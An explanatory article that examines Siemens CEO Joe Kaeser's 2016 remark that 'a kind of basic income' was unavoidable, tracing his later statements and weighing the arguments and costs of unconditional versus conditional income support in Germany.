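# Joe Kaeser's 2016 remarks on automation and basic income

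## What did Joe Kaeser say about basic income in November 2016?

In November 2016 Joe Kaeser, then chief executive of the German engineering group Siemens, told an economic summit in Berlin that digital change would leave some people behind, so "a kind of basic income" would be completely unavoidable. A basic income is a regular cash payment from the state meant to secure a minimum standard of living. Many readers thought Kaeser supported an unconditional basic income, which goes to everyone regardless of need or employment. Two days after the first newspaper report, Siemens said he was not demanding an unconditional one.

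Kaeser, a Bavarian born in 1957, studied business administration in Regensburg and joined Siemens in 1980. He worked mostly in finance and strategy and was chief financial officer for seven years before becoming chief executive. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Joe Kaeser*, gives his term as 2013 to 2021. In 2016 Siemens employed almost 370,000 people, about a third of them in Germany. It made trains, turbines and medical equipment, as well as products that let factories run with less labour. *Ingenuity for life*, a presentation that a member of the Siemens managing board gave at Hanover that April, described the company's business as electrification, automation and digitalization (Helmrich, 2016). Digitalization, the word Kaeser used most for the change he had in mind, means the spread of software, sensors and networks through industry and services. He was therefore describing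 the effects of products his own company sold. Ten days before the newspaper report, Siemens announced an annual profit of 5.6 billion euros after tax, according to *Archiv der Meldungen* (2016), the news page for Siemens employees run by the metalworkers' union IG Metall.

Kaeser made the remarks at the economic summit (Wirtschaftsgipfel) of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large national daily based in Munich. Roland Berger's *Süddeutsche Zeitung Wirtschaftsgipfel, Berlin, Germany* (2019), an announcement of a later edition, describes three days of discussions and debates with more than 70 speakers from politics, business, science and culture, again including Kaeser.

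### Basic income and minimum income

German has three terms here that sound alike, and the dispute over Kaeser's remark turns on the differences between them.

*Grundeinkommen*, basic income, is the loosest. The bare word leaves open who gets the money and on what terms.

*Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*, unconditional basic income, is much narrower and means the same as "universal basic income" in English. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and supporters, applies three main criteria: the state pays individuals rather than households, pays them regardless of their other income, and requires no work in return. Straubhaar (2017), in *On the Economics of a Universal Basic Income*, describes a monthly payment to everybody from birth to death, with no application or preconditions, which should cover a socially acceptable subsistence minimum. Smolenski,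 Mohr and Bothfeld (2018), in *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*, a working paper for IG Metall, find much the same criteria in the German proposals. They specify that a partner's income does not count either, and that recipients have no duty to look for a job or do something useful for the community.

Even this narrower term covers plans that have little in common politically. The amounts proposed in Germany ranged from less than the existing welfare benefit to more than 1,000 euros a month. Straubhaar, a Hamburg economist, wanted the payment to replace statutory pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance, while supporters on the left wanted it in addition to them.

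Germany already had a means-tested minimum income, *Grundsicherung*. For people able to work, it was then called Arbeitslosengeld II, or commonly Hartz IV, after the labour market reforms of the early 2000s. The job centre looks at the household's income and savings, makes up what is missing, and expects the claimant to seek work. According to Smolenski and colleagues, the standard rate for a single person in 2018 was 416 euros a month, and the average entitlement with housing costs was about 730 euros. The state spent 42.7 billion euros on this benefit for jobseekers in 2016, out of 918 billion in total social spending.

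A Siemens board member would receive an unconditional basic income but nothing from the means-tested minimum income. An unemployed fitter who turned down every job offer would keep his full basic income but could lose part of the minimum income. Such requirements are called conditionality. A benefit may depend on need, on conduct such as looking for work or retraining, or on both.

### The remark, phrase by phrase

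Max Hägler reported the remark in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* on 20 November 2016, under the headline "Siemens-Chef plädiert für ein Grundeinkommen" ("Siemens chief argues for a basic income"). In March 2018, Smolenski and colleagues printed the fullest version of the wording outside the newspaper, crediting Hägler's article. The table follows their version, which can't be checked against a recording of the session because none has been found.

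| German | Close translation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Als Konsequenz des digitalen Wandels … würden absehbar | As a consequence of digital change, foreseeably | Paraphrase |
| "einige auf der Strecke bleiben" | some [would] be left behind | Quoted |
| "weil sie mit der Geschwindigkeit auf der Welt einfach nicht mehr mitkommen" | because they simply can no longer keep up with the speed in the world | Quoted |
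| Auf sie warten könne man jedoch nicht | One could not wait for them, however | Paraphrase |
| denn dann würden Deutschland und Europa verlieren | because then Germany and Europe would lose | Paraphrase |
| Also müsse die Gesellschaft dafür sorgen | So society had to see to it | Paraphrase |
| "dass die Menschen versorgt sind" | that people are provided for | Quoted |
| sie müssten sehen | they had to see | Paraphrase |
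| "Da ist einer da, der hilft mir." | There is someone there who helps me. | Quoted |
| Deshalb werde | Therefore | Paraphrase |
| "eine Art Grundeinkommen völlig unvermeidlich sein" | a kind of basic income [would] be completely unavoidable | Quoted |

The verb forms outside the quotation marks (*könne*, *müsse*, *werde*) are the ones German writers use for reported speech, so it is clear which words are Kaeser's and which are someone else's summary. It is less clear who wrote the summary, because Smolenski and colleagues may have shortened Hägler's sentences as they copied them. This matters most for the hardest step in the argument, that the country cannot wait for those who fall behind, because no direct quotation of it survives. The thought does sound like Kaeser, who said of Germany's European partners that "we shouldn't let them hold us back" in other remarks to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*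 summit, reported in Bloomberg's *Siemens CEO Calls for `Germany First' Where Europe Falls Behind*.

The quoted phrases are better supported. On 23 November 2016, IG Metall had already printed the words about people who cannot keep up, and they match the 2018 version exactly. Both versions probably come from Hägler, so the match shows that the words were copied accurately but does not independently confirm that Kaeser said them.

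*Auf der Strecke bleiben* is a common idiom, close to "fall by the wayside". Kaeser applied it to *einige*, "some", which is far from a forecast of mass unemployment. *Versorgt* means looked after, with food and shelter as much as with money. *Völlig unvermeidlich*, "completely unavoidable", is a strong prediction, but it doesn't show that Kaeser wanted what he predicted.

Kaeser also used the phrase *eine Art*, "a kind of", which in German, as in English, describes something that resembles the thing named without quite being it. His reasoning also starts from people who cannot keep up, and the person he imagines saying that someone is there to help is in difficulty. Nothing in that reasoning requires a payment to people who are doing well. But Germany already had a means-tested minimum income, and if he had meant only that, he would have had little left to predict. The future tense suggests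 something the country did not yet have, perhaps a more generous benefit or one with fewer duties attached, though it is unclear from the quoted words which he meant.

Kaeser's remarks do not include the words "universal" or "unconditional". He did not give an amount or a year, or explain who would pay, whether the new income would replace existing benefits or add to them, or whether recipients would have to retrain. An actual proposal for a basic income would need to address nearly all of these points, so it is safer to treat the remark as a loosely worded prediction than as a proposal.

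The surviving German also doesn't mention artificial intelligence. In Basic Income News, BIEN's news service, McFarland (2016) summarised Kaeser in English as saying that a basic income would eventually be necessary to protect workers displaced by "artificial intelligence and automation". The phrase may reflect something in the rest of Hägler's article, or it may be McFarland's gloss. In the surviving German, the cause is digital change, which leaves some people behind because it is so fast. This is a broader complaint than displacement by machines, since someone can fail to keep up with new software, products or competitors without a machine taking over their job.

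Hägler's report is dated 20 November. Kaspar (2018), in slides on basic income, gives that as the date of Kaeser's remark, but Smolenski and colleagues say only that he spoke at the summit in November 2016.

### How the wording changed in the retelling

Some reports soon dropped Kaeser's qualification "eine Art" ("a kind of"). Hägler's headline already had him arguing for "ein Grundeinkommen". On 23 November, a day after the company's denial, IG Metall ran the headline "Kaeser: 'Grundeinkommen völlig unvermeidlich'" and explained underneath that he was talking about the much-discussed *unconditional* basic income. The union has a seat on Siemens's supervisory board. Kaspar kept "eine Art Grundeinkommen" in quotation marks but wrote that Kaeser "fordert" (demands) it. McFarland also wrote that the newspaper had reported a demand, but she set out the company's correction and called the initial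 report "perhaps misleading".

Readers had some reason to interpret the remark as they did, because other German executives had supported a basic income earlier that year. According to Basic Income News, Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, told the weekly *Die Zeit* in January 2016 that a basic income could give people security through the digital upheaval, and that taxes on the profits of large internet firms could pay for it. A week later Bernd Leukert, a board member at the software company SAP, recommended one in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. In June Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income, with 23.1 per cent in favour, and in September German campaigners founded a party, Bündnis Grundeinkommen, solely to promote the idea. Kaeser seemed to be the next executive to support it, but unlike Höttges, he did not suggest a source of money.

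The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* followed Hägler's article with a week-long series on basic income. One piece returned to Götz Werner, the founder of the drugstore chain dm, who wanted everyone to receive 1,000 euros a month unconditionally. Ronald Heinrich of Bündnis Grundeinkommen told Basic Income News that Kaeser's remarks were a "tipping point" in German media coverage. Heinrich had an obvious interest in thinking so, but a week-long series in a major newspaper is a large response to one sentence at a conference.

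### The Hamburg speech a month earlier

The thinking behind the remark is easier to follow in a speech Kaeser gave on 18 October 2016 to the Übersee-Club, a business society in Hamburg. The club printed it as *Führen im digitalen Zeitalter* (2016) ("Leading in the Digital Age"). He discussed whether German companies could adapt to the changes ahead, which he called almost a question of fate.

Kaeser's main theme was speed. He told the club that in the 1960s a company stayed in the S&P 500, the index of large American listed firms, for 60 years on average. By 2016 the average was about 16 years, and at that pace about three quarters of the companies then in the index would be gone by 2027. He also described a mistake by Siemens. In 1980 the company introduced a digital switching system for public telephone networks, and in less than a decade it led the world market. At the end of the 1980s,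 by Kaeser's account, some young men from Cisco, a Silicon Valley company, came to Munich to ask Siemens to invest in telephone calls over the internet, and its engineers sent them away. Siemens later had to give up a business that had brought in more than a quarter of its sales, which Kaeser called a bitter lesson for the company and for the many people who lost their jobs.

Kaeser concluded that the internet cuts out the middleman and that companies that add no value drop out of the chain. "Das schwächste Glied wird eliminiert" ("The weakest link is eliminated"), he said. He called these the rules of "digital Darwinism".

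In Kaeser's Hamburg remarks, the weakest link was a company. A month later in Berlin, he applied the same reasoning to people. This is harder because a person who fails to adapt still has rent to pay, while a company can disappear from an index. Here he brings in a basic income of some kind.

Kaeser had not mentioned basic income, or any other kind of payment, in his Hamburg speech. For most of the speech he treated industry as a source of work, claiming that each manufacturing job creates up to two more in other sectors. Near the end, he said many people worried whether anyone would still need them, whether an algorithm or a robot would do their work, or even whether artificial intelligence would end up steering human beings. He said politicians, scientists, business and the media had to take these worries seriously and bring people along. Digitalization "muss inklusiv sein" (must be inclusive),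 he said, and all levels of society should gain from it. He closed by saying that Europe should take the weaker and less confident members of society with it, and by referring to the values of the social market economy, the German combination of free markets and social insurance.

A few paragraphs earlier in the speech, he had complained that hard-working and successful people had to defend themselves for earning "ein paar Euro mehr" (a few euros more) than those who call on the state to put things right. He said achievement had to be rewarded again. Someone with this view could still want a decent safety net, but would be unlikely to champion equal payments to everyone regardless of effort. The speech is only indirect evidence of what he meant in Berlin, but it makes it less likely that "eine Art" (a kind of) was just a verbal tic.

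Kaeser soon had another chance to return to the subject. The Siemens works councils, the employees' elected representatives, held their annual assembly in Berlin on 23 and 24 November, and IG Metall had announced that he would attend. The theme was technological and social upheaval inside and outside the company. The union's notices about the assembly do not mention a basic income. Its item about the "unavoidable" basic income quotes his words from the summit, but it was published on the first day of the assembly and could easily be mistaken for a report from there.

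## Did Kaeser support an unconditional basic income, then or later?

Kaeser is not known to have spoken in favour of an unconditional basic income, in 2016 or later. The Siemens press office came closest to a direct answer on 22 November 2016, two days after Hägler's article, when it denied in a tweet that he was demanding one.

### The tweet of 22 November

Siemens posted its statement as an image, and the exact words have not been found. Only an English paraphrase remains, which McFarland published on 2 December. By her account, Kaeser did not demand an unconditional basic income. He believed the state must offset the hardships of people whose jobs suffer from technological progress, but did not believe this support must be unconditional. McFarland does not mark where the tweet ends and her own explanation begins, so the second half of the paraphrase may be partly hers.

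A later item in Basic Income News reports the same tweet slightly differently, saying that Kaeser did not believe *the basic income* needed to be unconditional. In McFarland's version, he still wants "support", which could mean Germany's existing means-tested minimum income or even ordinary unemployment insurance. In the later version, he still expects a basic income, but with conditions. The German text of the tweet would probably show which version is more accurate.

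McFarland called the tweet a "disavowal of UBI", and taken literally it was, but it hardly withdrew Kaeser's remark. He had spoken of "a kind of basic income" and had not used the word "unconditional", so Siemens was disavowing something he is not known to have said. Neither paraphrase has him deny that a basic income of some kind is coming, or that the state has to look after people who fall behind. The tweet ruled out only the most generous meaning of "a kind of", and did so fairly weakly. Someone who does not demand a thing may still be open to it, and thinking that support *need not* be unconditional is different from thinking that it *must not* be. Judging by the tweet alone, Kaeser might have had no view on an unconditional basic income.

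Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom started from much the same premise as Kaeser but spoke explicitly of an unconditional basic income. In an interview with the business daily *Handelsblatt* on 20 December 2016, which Basic Income News quotes in German, he said there would be phases in which people had no work, retrained or worked only part-time, and that the welfare state would have to bridge them. He asked why its complicated system of support should not be replaced with a "bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen". A month earlier, Siemens had made a point of distancing Kaeser, its chief executive, from the word "unconditional".

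People continued to associate Kaeser with an unconditional basic income after the correction. IG Metall's summary for Siemens employees on 23 November included the word "unconditional" and left out the previous day's correction. The employee representatives were still using the phrase in their 2017 dispute with him over job cuts. In IG Metall's *Offener Brief an die Siemens-Familie*, an open letter to the founding family, they wrote that he philosophized in public about "bedingungslose Grundeinkommen" (unconditional basic income) while neglecting his responsibility to his own staff. The letter is good evidence of how people at Siemens remembered the remark, but not of what he had meant by it.

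### The shareholder speech of February 2017

Ten weeks after the tweet, on 1 February 2017, Kaeser addressed the company's annual shareholders' meeting in Munich. Siemens published the English text as *Annual Shareholders’ Meeting of Siemens AG* (2017). Most of the speech covered company business, including a record operating year, a dividend of 3.60 euros and power stations for Egypt delivered ahead of the promised capacity. Towards the end he named five forces that would affect the world and the company: populism, global migration, climate change, short-term thinking and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a common label for the arrival of digital technology in industry. He then praised the roughly 165,000 employees who owned Siemens shares, and moved from ownership in the company to sharing in society.

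In this last passage, headed "Social Market Economy 2.0", Kaeser invoked Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's first economics minister, and said the task now was to reinterpret the social market economy for the digital age. The new version would stand for solidarity and "against the gap between above and below". He said society had to make adequate care for the elderly possible and be "an advocate for the weakest". A supporter of an unconditional basic income could have agreed with everything up to this point.

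Kaeser's next remarks are harder for supporters of an unconditional basic income to endorse. He said society also had to create the right incentives to perform, which meant that it should "provide support and make demands". It therefore had to set its conditions and "be rigorous in their application".

The pairing of support and demands very probably translates *Fördern und Fordern*, the motto of the labour market reforms that produced Hartz IV. Most Germans in the hall would have recognised the allusion, and very few would have associated it with a payment that comes without duties.

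This is Kaeser's clearest known statement on conditionality. He was speaking for himself from a prepared text, whereas the tweet came from a press office. He used the word "conditions" and wanted society to enforce them strictly. That position is much stronger than saying that support need not be unconditional, and it is incompatible with an unconditional basic income.

This argument has a gap, however, because the speech never mentions basic income. Kaeser did not say which benefits he had in mind, or whether the conditions concerned need, job search or retraining. He may not have been thinking only of jobseekers, because he had just listed migration among the five forces, and he said the new order stood for "global societal integration". His view of basic income therefore has to be inferred from the passage, which gives his general view of what society owes and may ask in return. The inference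 is safe, because the alternative is that he wanted strict conditions in general but an exception for what would be one of the largest payments the state made.

Kaeser also did not explain in the speech what would have been new about his "kind of basic income". Germany's minimum income already combined support with demands on recipients. He may have meant an entitlement for people who retrain after their skills become outdated, but nothing he said in Munich suggests this.

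The speech is much more concrete about training. Kaeser said Siemens was spending around 500 million euros a year on it, teaching robotics to electrical engineers and digital analysis of operating data to service technicians. Production specialists were learning to work with "digital twins", software models that engineers test before a product or factory is built.

### From provision to training

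Training soon became Kaeser's main answer. After the federal election of September 2017, Siemens released his short comment in German and English, *Kommentar Joe Kaeser zu den Ergebnissen der Bundestagswahl* (2017). He asked the next government to invest in the digital world, education, apprenticeships and, "above all", further training for people already at work. He summed up the aim as combining "Industrie 4.0", the German name for digitally networked manufacturing, with "Social Market Economy 2.0". In February he had associated the second phrase with care for the weakest and with conditions. In September he linked it to training and mentioned no new benefit.

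The English and German versions differ on who should profit. In English, Kaeser wants the industrial revolution to let "all people" profit to the greatest possible extent. The German has "möglichst alle Menschen", which is closer to "as many people as possible" and allows that some may not profit. This fits better with his November remark in Berlin that some would be left behind.

But he now wanted something different for such people. The nationalist AfD had just won seats in the Bundestag for the first time, and Kaeser called this a defeat for Germany's elites, who had dismissed the party's voters as marginal. He wrote that the task now was to bring in those who felt passed over and give them prospects (*Perspektiven*). In November 2016 he had wanted people to be provided for (*versorgt*). People who need providing for may never catch up, so an income is a fairly natural remedy. Training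 fits better with giving people prospects, because they are still expected to catch up.

Kaeser raised basic income again in January 2018, in his World Economic Forum article *The world is changing. Here’s how companies must adapt*. This is the only known later text in which he names it. He expected millions of jobs to disappear and millions of others to replace them, and he warned of unrest and "anarchy" if societies split into winners and losers. He proposed an inclusive capitalism modelled on the social market economy, a "revolution in training and education" led by government and business together, and more willingness to innovate. He then raised what he called the tough questions, asking how society could secure the future of people whose jobs machines would eliminate, whether "we need a guaranteed basic income", and whether software and robots should be taxed.

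He left all of them unanswered. Fourteen months earlier he had called a kind of basic income "completely unavoidable", and now he was asking whether anyone needed one. The new adjective, "guaranteed", does little to clarify whether he meant an unconditional income, since "guaranteed income" in English often refers to a means-tested floor under people's earnings. His question about taxing software and robots is the only hint in his known statements of how a basic income might be funded. He did not connect the two, and such a tax would have fallen on the kind of products Siemens sold.

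Kaeser was more optimistic later that month. At a reception in Davos on 24 January, he put the company's balance at 3,000 jobs lost and about 15,000 created, according to Presseportal's *Siemens CEO at ZEIT Reception Davos* (2018). A week later he discussed jobs across Germany in a speech to shareholders, published as *Hauptversammlung der Siemens AG* (2018). He cited a McKinsey study estimating that by 2030 up to three million workers in Germany would have to learn new skills and up to nine million would have to look for a different job. In the extreme case, he said, that was one worker in three. He asked whether everyone should be afraid and answered, "Ich denke nicht" ("I don't think so"). He predicted millions of new jobs of other kinds and said every earlier industrial revolution had created more work than it destroyed. The fourth would do the same, he said, "if we do it right".

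For Kaeser, handling the change well meant teaching digital skills in kindergartens, schools and universities, and retraining employees. He said politicians and employers both had to do much more. The speech does not mention basic income. It does mention sharing gains within the company. Siemens was about to distribute 400 million euros to employees below management level, mostly in shares, with up to almost 4,000 euros each. Such payments depend on having a job at Siemens, so they don't help people whom the change has put out of work.

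Kaeser's tone had changed since 2016, when he spoke of people who "simply" could not keep up and did not blame them. In the same 2018 speech, he said that whoever does not accept change ultimately shares responsibility when jobs disappear. He was now talking about people who refuse to accept change. He may have been thinking more of unions and politicians who resisted restructuring than of people on benefits, but a welfare system that attaches duties to its payments rests on the same distinction between inability and refusal.

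### A divided society

By autumn 2018, Kaeser was talking less about jobs and more about social division. On 16 October, he sat on a panel about artificial intelligence and the future of work at the Fortune Global Forum, a business conference in Toronto. Jenkins reported in *Siemens CEO Joe Kaeser* (2018) that Kaeser called the "societal divide" the biggest challenge facing business leaders, citing the homelessness around Silicon Valley. Kaeser also said that the internet is binary by nature and "divides the world into winners and losers".

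The report of the panel doesn't mention a basic income, though a panel on this subject would have been an obvious place to bring one up. Kaeser urged the executives in the room to act themselves and not wait for governments. "Do politics help us? Absolutely not," he said. A basic income of any kind is a payment by the state, and he was telling his audience to expect little from governments.

He returned to the theme in Berlin on 31 October, at a press conference about a new technology centre in Siemensstadt, the district that grew up around the company's factories. According to *Siemens CEO* (2018), a report by the German news agency dpa, he asked how to integrate "an increasingly split society". He again described the stretch between San Francisco and San Jose, with its billionaires and its many people "who could actually work, but have no home". He added that even people with "a completely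 normal job" had trouble finding a reasonable place to live in and around Munich. Siemens wanted to do things differently in Berlin and planned housing alongside the research buildings on the site. He also called for Germany to move boldly on digitalization.

These remarks are not further support for a basic income. The people Kaeser described in Munich had jobs and were struggling with the housing market. A cash payment might help them with the rent, but he proposed flats instead.

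Kaeser's forecast of job losses had not shrunk by June 2019, when Axios' *The days of the conglomerate are dead* (2019) reported that he expected hundreds of thousands or even millions of jobs to vanish. The cause this time was the break-up of large, mixed industrial groups under pressure from new technology and trade nationalism. The figure is the reporter's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. Kaeser advised companies to concentrate on what they do best, produce locally wherever they sell, and build political ties in each country. The article contains no proposal for the people who would lose their jobs.

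Kaeser does not mention basic income by name in any known interview from 2019 to 2026, in German or English. This is weak evidence that he stayed silent on it, since a thorough search of German newspaper archives could still find such an interview. His author page at the World Economic Forum is further weak evidence. It lists him as chairman of the supervisory boards of Siemens Energy and Daimler Truck and describes him as passionate about "inclusive capitalism". The summaries of his articles there cover company reporting, the energy transition and trade with China, and none mentions a basic income.

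## Does his argument show that a basic income is unavoidable?

Kaeser's argument supports helping people whose skills lose their value. It does not show that the help has to be an unconditional basic income, and Germany already had a means-tested minimum income for people in that position. In order, his reasoning in Berlin ran:

1. Digital change is speeding up the economy (a forecast).
2. Some workers cannot keep pace with it (a forecast).
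3. If Germany and Europe wait for these workers, they will lose (a forecast).
4. Society has to see that such people are provided for (a value judgement).
5. A kind of basic income is therefore completely unavoidable (the conclusion).

To prove that a basic income was unavoidable, Kaeser would have had to show that his forecasts were right and that no alternative, such as retraining, wage subsidies or the benefits Germany already paid, would be enough.

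### How many people would fall behind?

Smolenski and colleagues' paper for IG Metall collected several widely differing estimates of the jobs at risk. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that up to 47 per cent of American jobs could go. The Centre for European Economic Research applied their method to Germany in 2015 and found 42 per cent of employees in occupations that machines could probably take over. When it looked instead at the tasks people did within each occupation, the share fell to 12 per cent, because most jobs mix work that a machine can do with work that it can't. The Institute for Employment Research expected shrinking industries to shed about 200,000 jobs by 2025 and growing ones to add about 140,000, a net loss of only 60,000.

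Smolenski and colleagues concluded that digitalization would not destroy enough jobs to make a basic income necessary. This is a good reply to people who predict the end of work, but Kaeser had said only that "some" would be left behind. A net loss of 60,000 jobs could still mean that 200,000 people lose theirs, and many of them may be unable to do the new ones.

Thomas Sattelberger, a former board member at Continental and Deutsche Telekom, disputed the forecast on different grounds. In a February article for the business monthly *manager magazin*, Sattelberger (2017) argued that over the next decade Germany, unlike the United States, would lose more jobs to the shrinking number of workers than to robots. He concluded that the country had ten years to move people out of routine work and into technology, education, health and management. He wrote that the problem was "underqualified people"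 rather than over-intelligent machines.

Ageing weakens the case for expecting a general shortage of work. It helps individual workers less, because a redundant turbine fitter is not qualified to fill a nursing vacancy. Whether people "simply" cannot keep up, as Kaeser put it, depends on how many adults can learn a new occupation at a bearable cost, and neither Kaeser nor Sattelberger gave a figure. Sattelberger was confident that companies and schools could do most of the retraining, and from 2017 Kaeser also put more emphasis on training.

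The claim that Germany could not wait for people is the weakest of the forecasts. It assumes that the only choices are to wait for them or leave them behind, but a company can install new machinery at full speed and train its staff at the same time. Smolenski and colleagues wanted a legal right to further training, paid time off for it, and a right for works councils to initiate it. The state could also pay part of the wages of people whose output has fallen behind, so that employers still have a reason to hire them. Some of the money would go to employers who would have hired them anyway, but the workers would stay in a job and might catch up.

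### From "some people" to everyone

Hardly anyone in this debate denied that society should help people who lose their livelihoods. People disagreed about what form that help should take, and the two meanings of "a kind of basic income" lead to quite different results.

If Kaeser meant an unconditional basic income, his argument is incomplete. His reason for paying it was that some people need help, which does not imply that everyone should be paid. A supporter would also need to argue, for example, that means tests humiliate people or that almost everybody will soon be insecure. Kaeser gave no such reason, but other executives did.

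Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom based his argument on dignity. He told *Handelsblatt* in the December 2016 interview that he disliked a welfare state in which people who have worked all their lives still have to ask for help, and he thought a basic income might also encourage people to start businesses. Basic Income News reports that he also expected more project work and fewer permanent full-time posts, and wanted more respect for unpaid work such as caring for sick parents. These are reasons to drop the means test even if robots take very few jobs. But according to Futurism's *CEO Argues Universal Basic Income Is Necessary for Social Stability* (2017), Höttges did not know whether a basic income was the right idea, and he warned that there was "no such thing as a free lunch".

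Bernd Leukert of SAP made a more pessimistic forecast than Kaeser. According to BIEN's summary of his January 2016 interview, he feared that society would split into a wealthy, well-paid minority and a majority whose salaries digitalization threatened. If most people are at risk, much less of the money spent on a universal payment goes to people who don't need it. Leukert's forecast therefore supports a payment to everyone more strongly than Kaeser's, which concerned only "some" people.

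Götz Werner had been arguing for a basic income for a decade. In an interview with the Basler Zeitung (2006), he proposed starting with what an unemployed person already received, between 750 and 850 euros a month including housing. Everyone would get this amount, with a lower rate for children, and could earn more on top. He admitted that a person could live on it only "very modestly".

Bündnis Grundeinkommen campaigned for a basic income without relying on Kaeser's argument. Answering a questionnaire before the 2017 federal election, Bündnis Grundeinkommen (2017) explained that it had formed because the parties in parliament were doing nothing about the idea, and that it wanted to let voters choose it. Ronald Heinrich's "tipping point" concerned press coverage, which does not show that a basic income is unavoidable.

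If Kaeser meant conditional support, as the correction of November 2016 and his 2017 shareholder speech suggest, his conclusion follows fairly easily, since people who cannot earn a living need an income from somewhere. But it is then hardly a prediction, because Germany was already paying a minimum income close to this. Supporters of an unconditional basic income would not have accepted such support as a basic income at all. In *Radikal gerecht?* (2017), a criticism of Straubhaar's book, the campaigner Ronald Blaschke called Hartz IV "the opposite" of one.

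Some proposals fell between the existing minimum income and an unconditional basic income. In *Soziale Alternative oder Illusion?* (2018), Ralf Krämer, an economist at the services union ver.di, proposed a higher minimum income for people in need, with looser rules on savings and no sanctions, so recipients would not lose it for refusing a job. Smolenski and colleagues also wanted higher rates and milder rules about which jobs a claimant must accept. Both rejected an unconditional basic income, but their positions on the duty to work were closer to it than Kaeser's was when he told shareholders that society should be rigorous about its conditions. Even Sattelberger wanted to merge the minimum income, housing benefit, the child supplement and tax allowances into something simpler. Any of these reforms could be called "a kind of basic income" if the phrase is used loosely enough, but none of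 them was unavoidable.

### Wages, insurance and fairness

Smolenski and colleagues worried that Kaeser's remark hinted at a basic income as an *Auffangbecken*, a catch basin, for people whom society had left behind. Once the state had paid such people off, they argued, politicians would feel less pressure to help them back into decent work. Well-educated people would manage without that help, but those with few qualifications might never get back in. This is a stronger objection to Kaeser's argument than the dispute over job forecasts, because he spoke of providing for people and not of helping them return to work. It would also apply to a conditional payment, unless training came with it.

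IG Metall worried mainly that a basic income would lower wages. Employers could treat pay as a supplement to it and offer less, so the payment would act as a huge wage subsidy. Supporters on the left expect the opposite, because people with a basic income could turn down bad jobs and employers would then have to improve their offers. Smolenski and colleagues replied that very few workers would want to live on a basic income alone. The lowest pay grade in the metal industry of Baden-Württemberg was 2,299 euros a month in 2017, more than twice the 1,000 euros usually proposed for a basic income. Werner's foundation stated that earnings could fall by the amount of the basic income, which somewhat supports the union's view.

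Which side is right probably depends on the size of the payment. A large payment would let people refuse bad work, while a small one would mostly top up low wages. Paying only people who have lost their jobs avoids subsidizing low wages, though strict requirements to accept work can still push wages down.

Their objection about social insurance applies if a basic income would replace it. German pensions and unemployment benefit rise with earlier earnings and contributions, so a skilled worker gets well above the minimum. If a flat payment replaced them, that worker would have to buy cover for the difference from private insurers, who charge by risk and turn some people away. Supporters on the left would keep social insurance, which meets the objection but makes the plan far more expensive. Straubhaar accepted the replacement. In a later defence, *Grundeinkommen*, he conceded that a basic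 income was not perfect but thought it better than any alternative for adapting the welfare state to disruptive times.

Smolenski and colleagues objected that an unconditional income would be unfair because it would go to rich heirs as well as single parents, and would require nothing of people who could work. Supporters answer that the heirs would pay the money back in tax. Höttges admitted that some people would take advantage, but denied that Germany would become a "society of loafers", because people find meaning and identity in work. Opinion polls do little to settle the matter. In a survey by Splendid Research in autumn 2017, 58 per cent of Germans favoured an unconditional income after reading a definition. Support was 64 per cent when the definition stressed the advantages and 46 per cent when it stressed the drawbacks. Smolenski and colleagues suspected that most respondents barely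 knew how an unconditional income differed from the minimum income.

### What would it cost?

Sattelberger complained that the executives from Siemens, Telekom and SAP left open how much a basic income would cost and who would pay. This was a little hard on Höttges, who had at least suggested taxing profits, but none of the three is known to have given a total. The usual example is 1,000 euros a month for each of Germany's roughly 82.5 million inhabitants:

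1,000 euros × 12 months × 82.5 million people = 990 billion euros a year.

Germany's total tax revenue in 2016 was 705 billion euros, which already had to fund schools, police, roads and everything else. The 990 billion is the sum of all the payments. It overstates the net cost, because a basic income would replace some existing benefits and many recipients would pay part of it back in tax.

| Step in the calculation | Billion euros a year |
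|---|---|
| 1,000 euros a month for everyone | 990 |
| Cash benefits it could replace, with social insurance and services kept | about 90 |
| Still to find | about 900 |
| Yield from doubling all taxes on profits and income from wealth | about 160 |
| Left for other taxpayers | about 740 |

The savings figures come from Smolenski and colleagues, and the tax yield comes from Krämer, who assumed that the economy would stay the same size. On these figures, even doubling the taxes on profits and wealth would cover less than a fifth of what Höttges's idea required. A tax on robots, which Kaeser raised as a question in 2018, would not be a new source of money because, as Krämer pointed out, the owners of the machines would have to pay it.

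Plans that abolish social insurance look much cheaper. Social insurance paid out 554 billion euros in 2016, and the other welfare programmes that basic income supporters often want to replace cost 176 billion. Subtracting both from 990 billion leaves about 260 billion, provided the state keeps collecting today's insurance contributions as a tax. But people would have to buy health insurance out of their 1,000 euros. The constitution also protects pension rights that workers have already earned, and Krämer expected the changeover to take at least 40 years.

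Krämer calculated that the state would have to tax wages and pensions at an extra 44 per cent from the first euro to raise the remaining 740 billion. The average charge on gross wages, including social contributions, would rise from 34 to 78 per cent. That figure leaves out the 12,000 euros a year that each person would get back. Someone earning about 27,300 euros a year would pay 12,000 euros more in tax and so break even. Someone earning 15,000 would gain 5,400, and someone earning 50,000 would lose 10,000. The amount redistributed between households is therefore much less than 740 billion, and supporters are right that comparing the gross cost with tax revenue exaggerates the burden.

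The tax rate would still be so high that an employee would keep only about 22 cents of an extra euro on average, which would discourage overtime and strongly encourage undeclared work. Some supporters propose a negative income tax, in which the tax office subtracts each person's tax bill from the basic income and pays out only the difference. Less money would then pass through the treasury, but Krämer noted that tax rates would have to be just as high.

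Kaeser's reason for a payment, that people will lose their work to digital change, would justify spending far less than a universal income requires. If, for illustration, one million people lost their work this way, paying each of them 1,000 euros a month would cost 12 billion euros a year, a little over 1 per cent of the cost of paying everyone. Many of them would qualify for existing support, and if each already received the average minimum income of about 730 euros a month, the extra cost would be a little over 3 billion euros a year. The state would still have to decide who qualified, which supporters of an unconditional income dislike for good reason. But cost alone would not rule out a targeted payment, so Kaeser could not treat a universal one as the only way to help.

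### The job cuts of 2017

On 16 November 2017, a year after the Berlin summit, Kaeser's company announced that it would cut about 6,900 jobs worldwide over several years, half of them in Germany (Siemens, 2017). It planned to close its plants in Görlitz, with about 720 jobs, and Leipzig, with about 200. A week earlier, it had reported that annual profit rose 11 per cent to 6.2 billion euros, according to The Jakarta Post's *Siemens faces German union showdown over layoffs* (2017).

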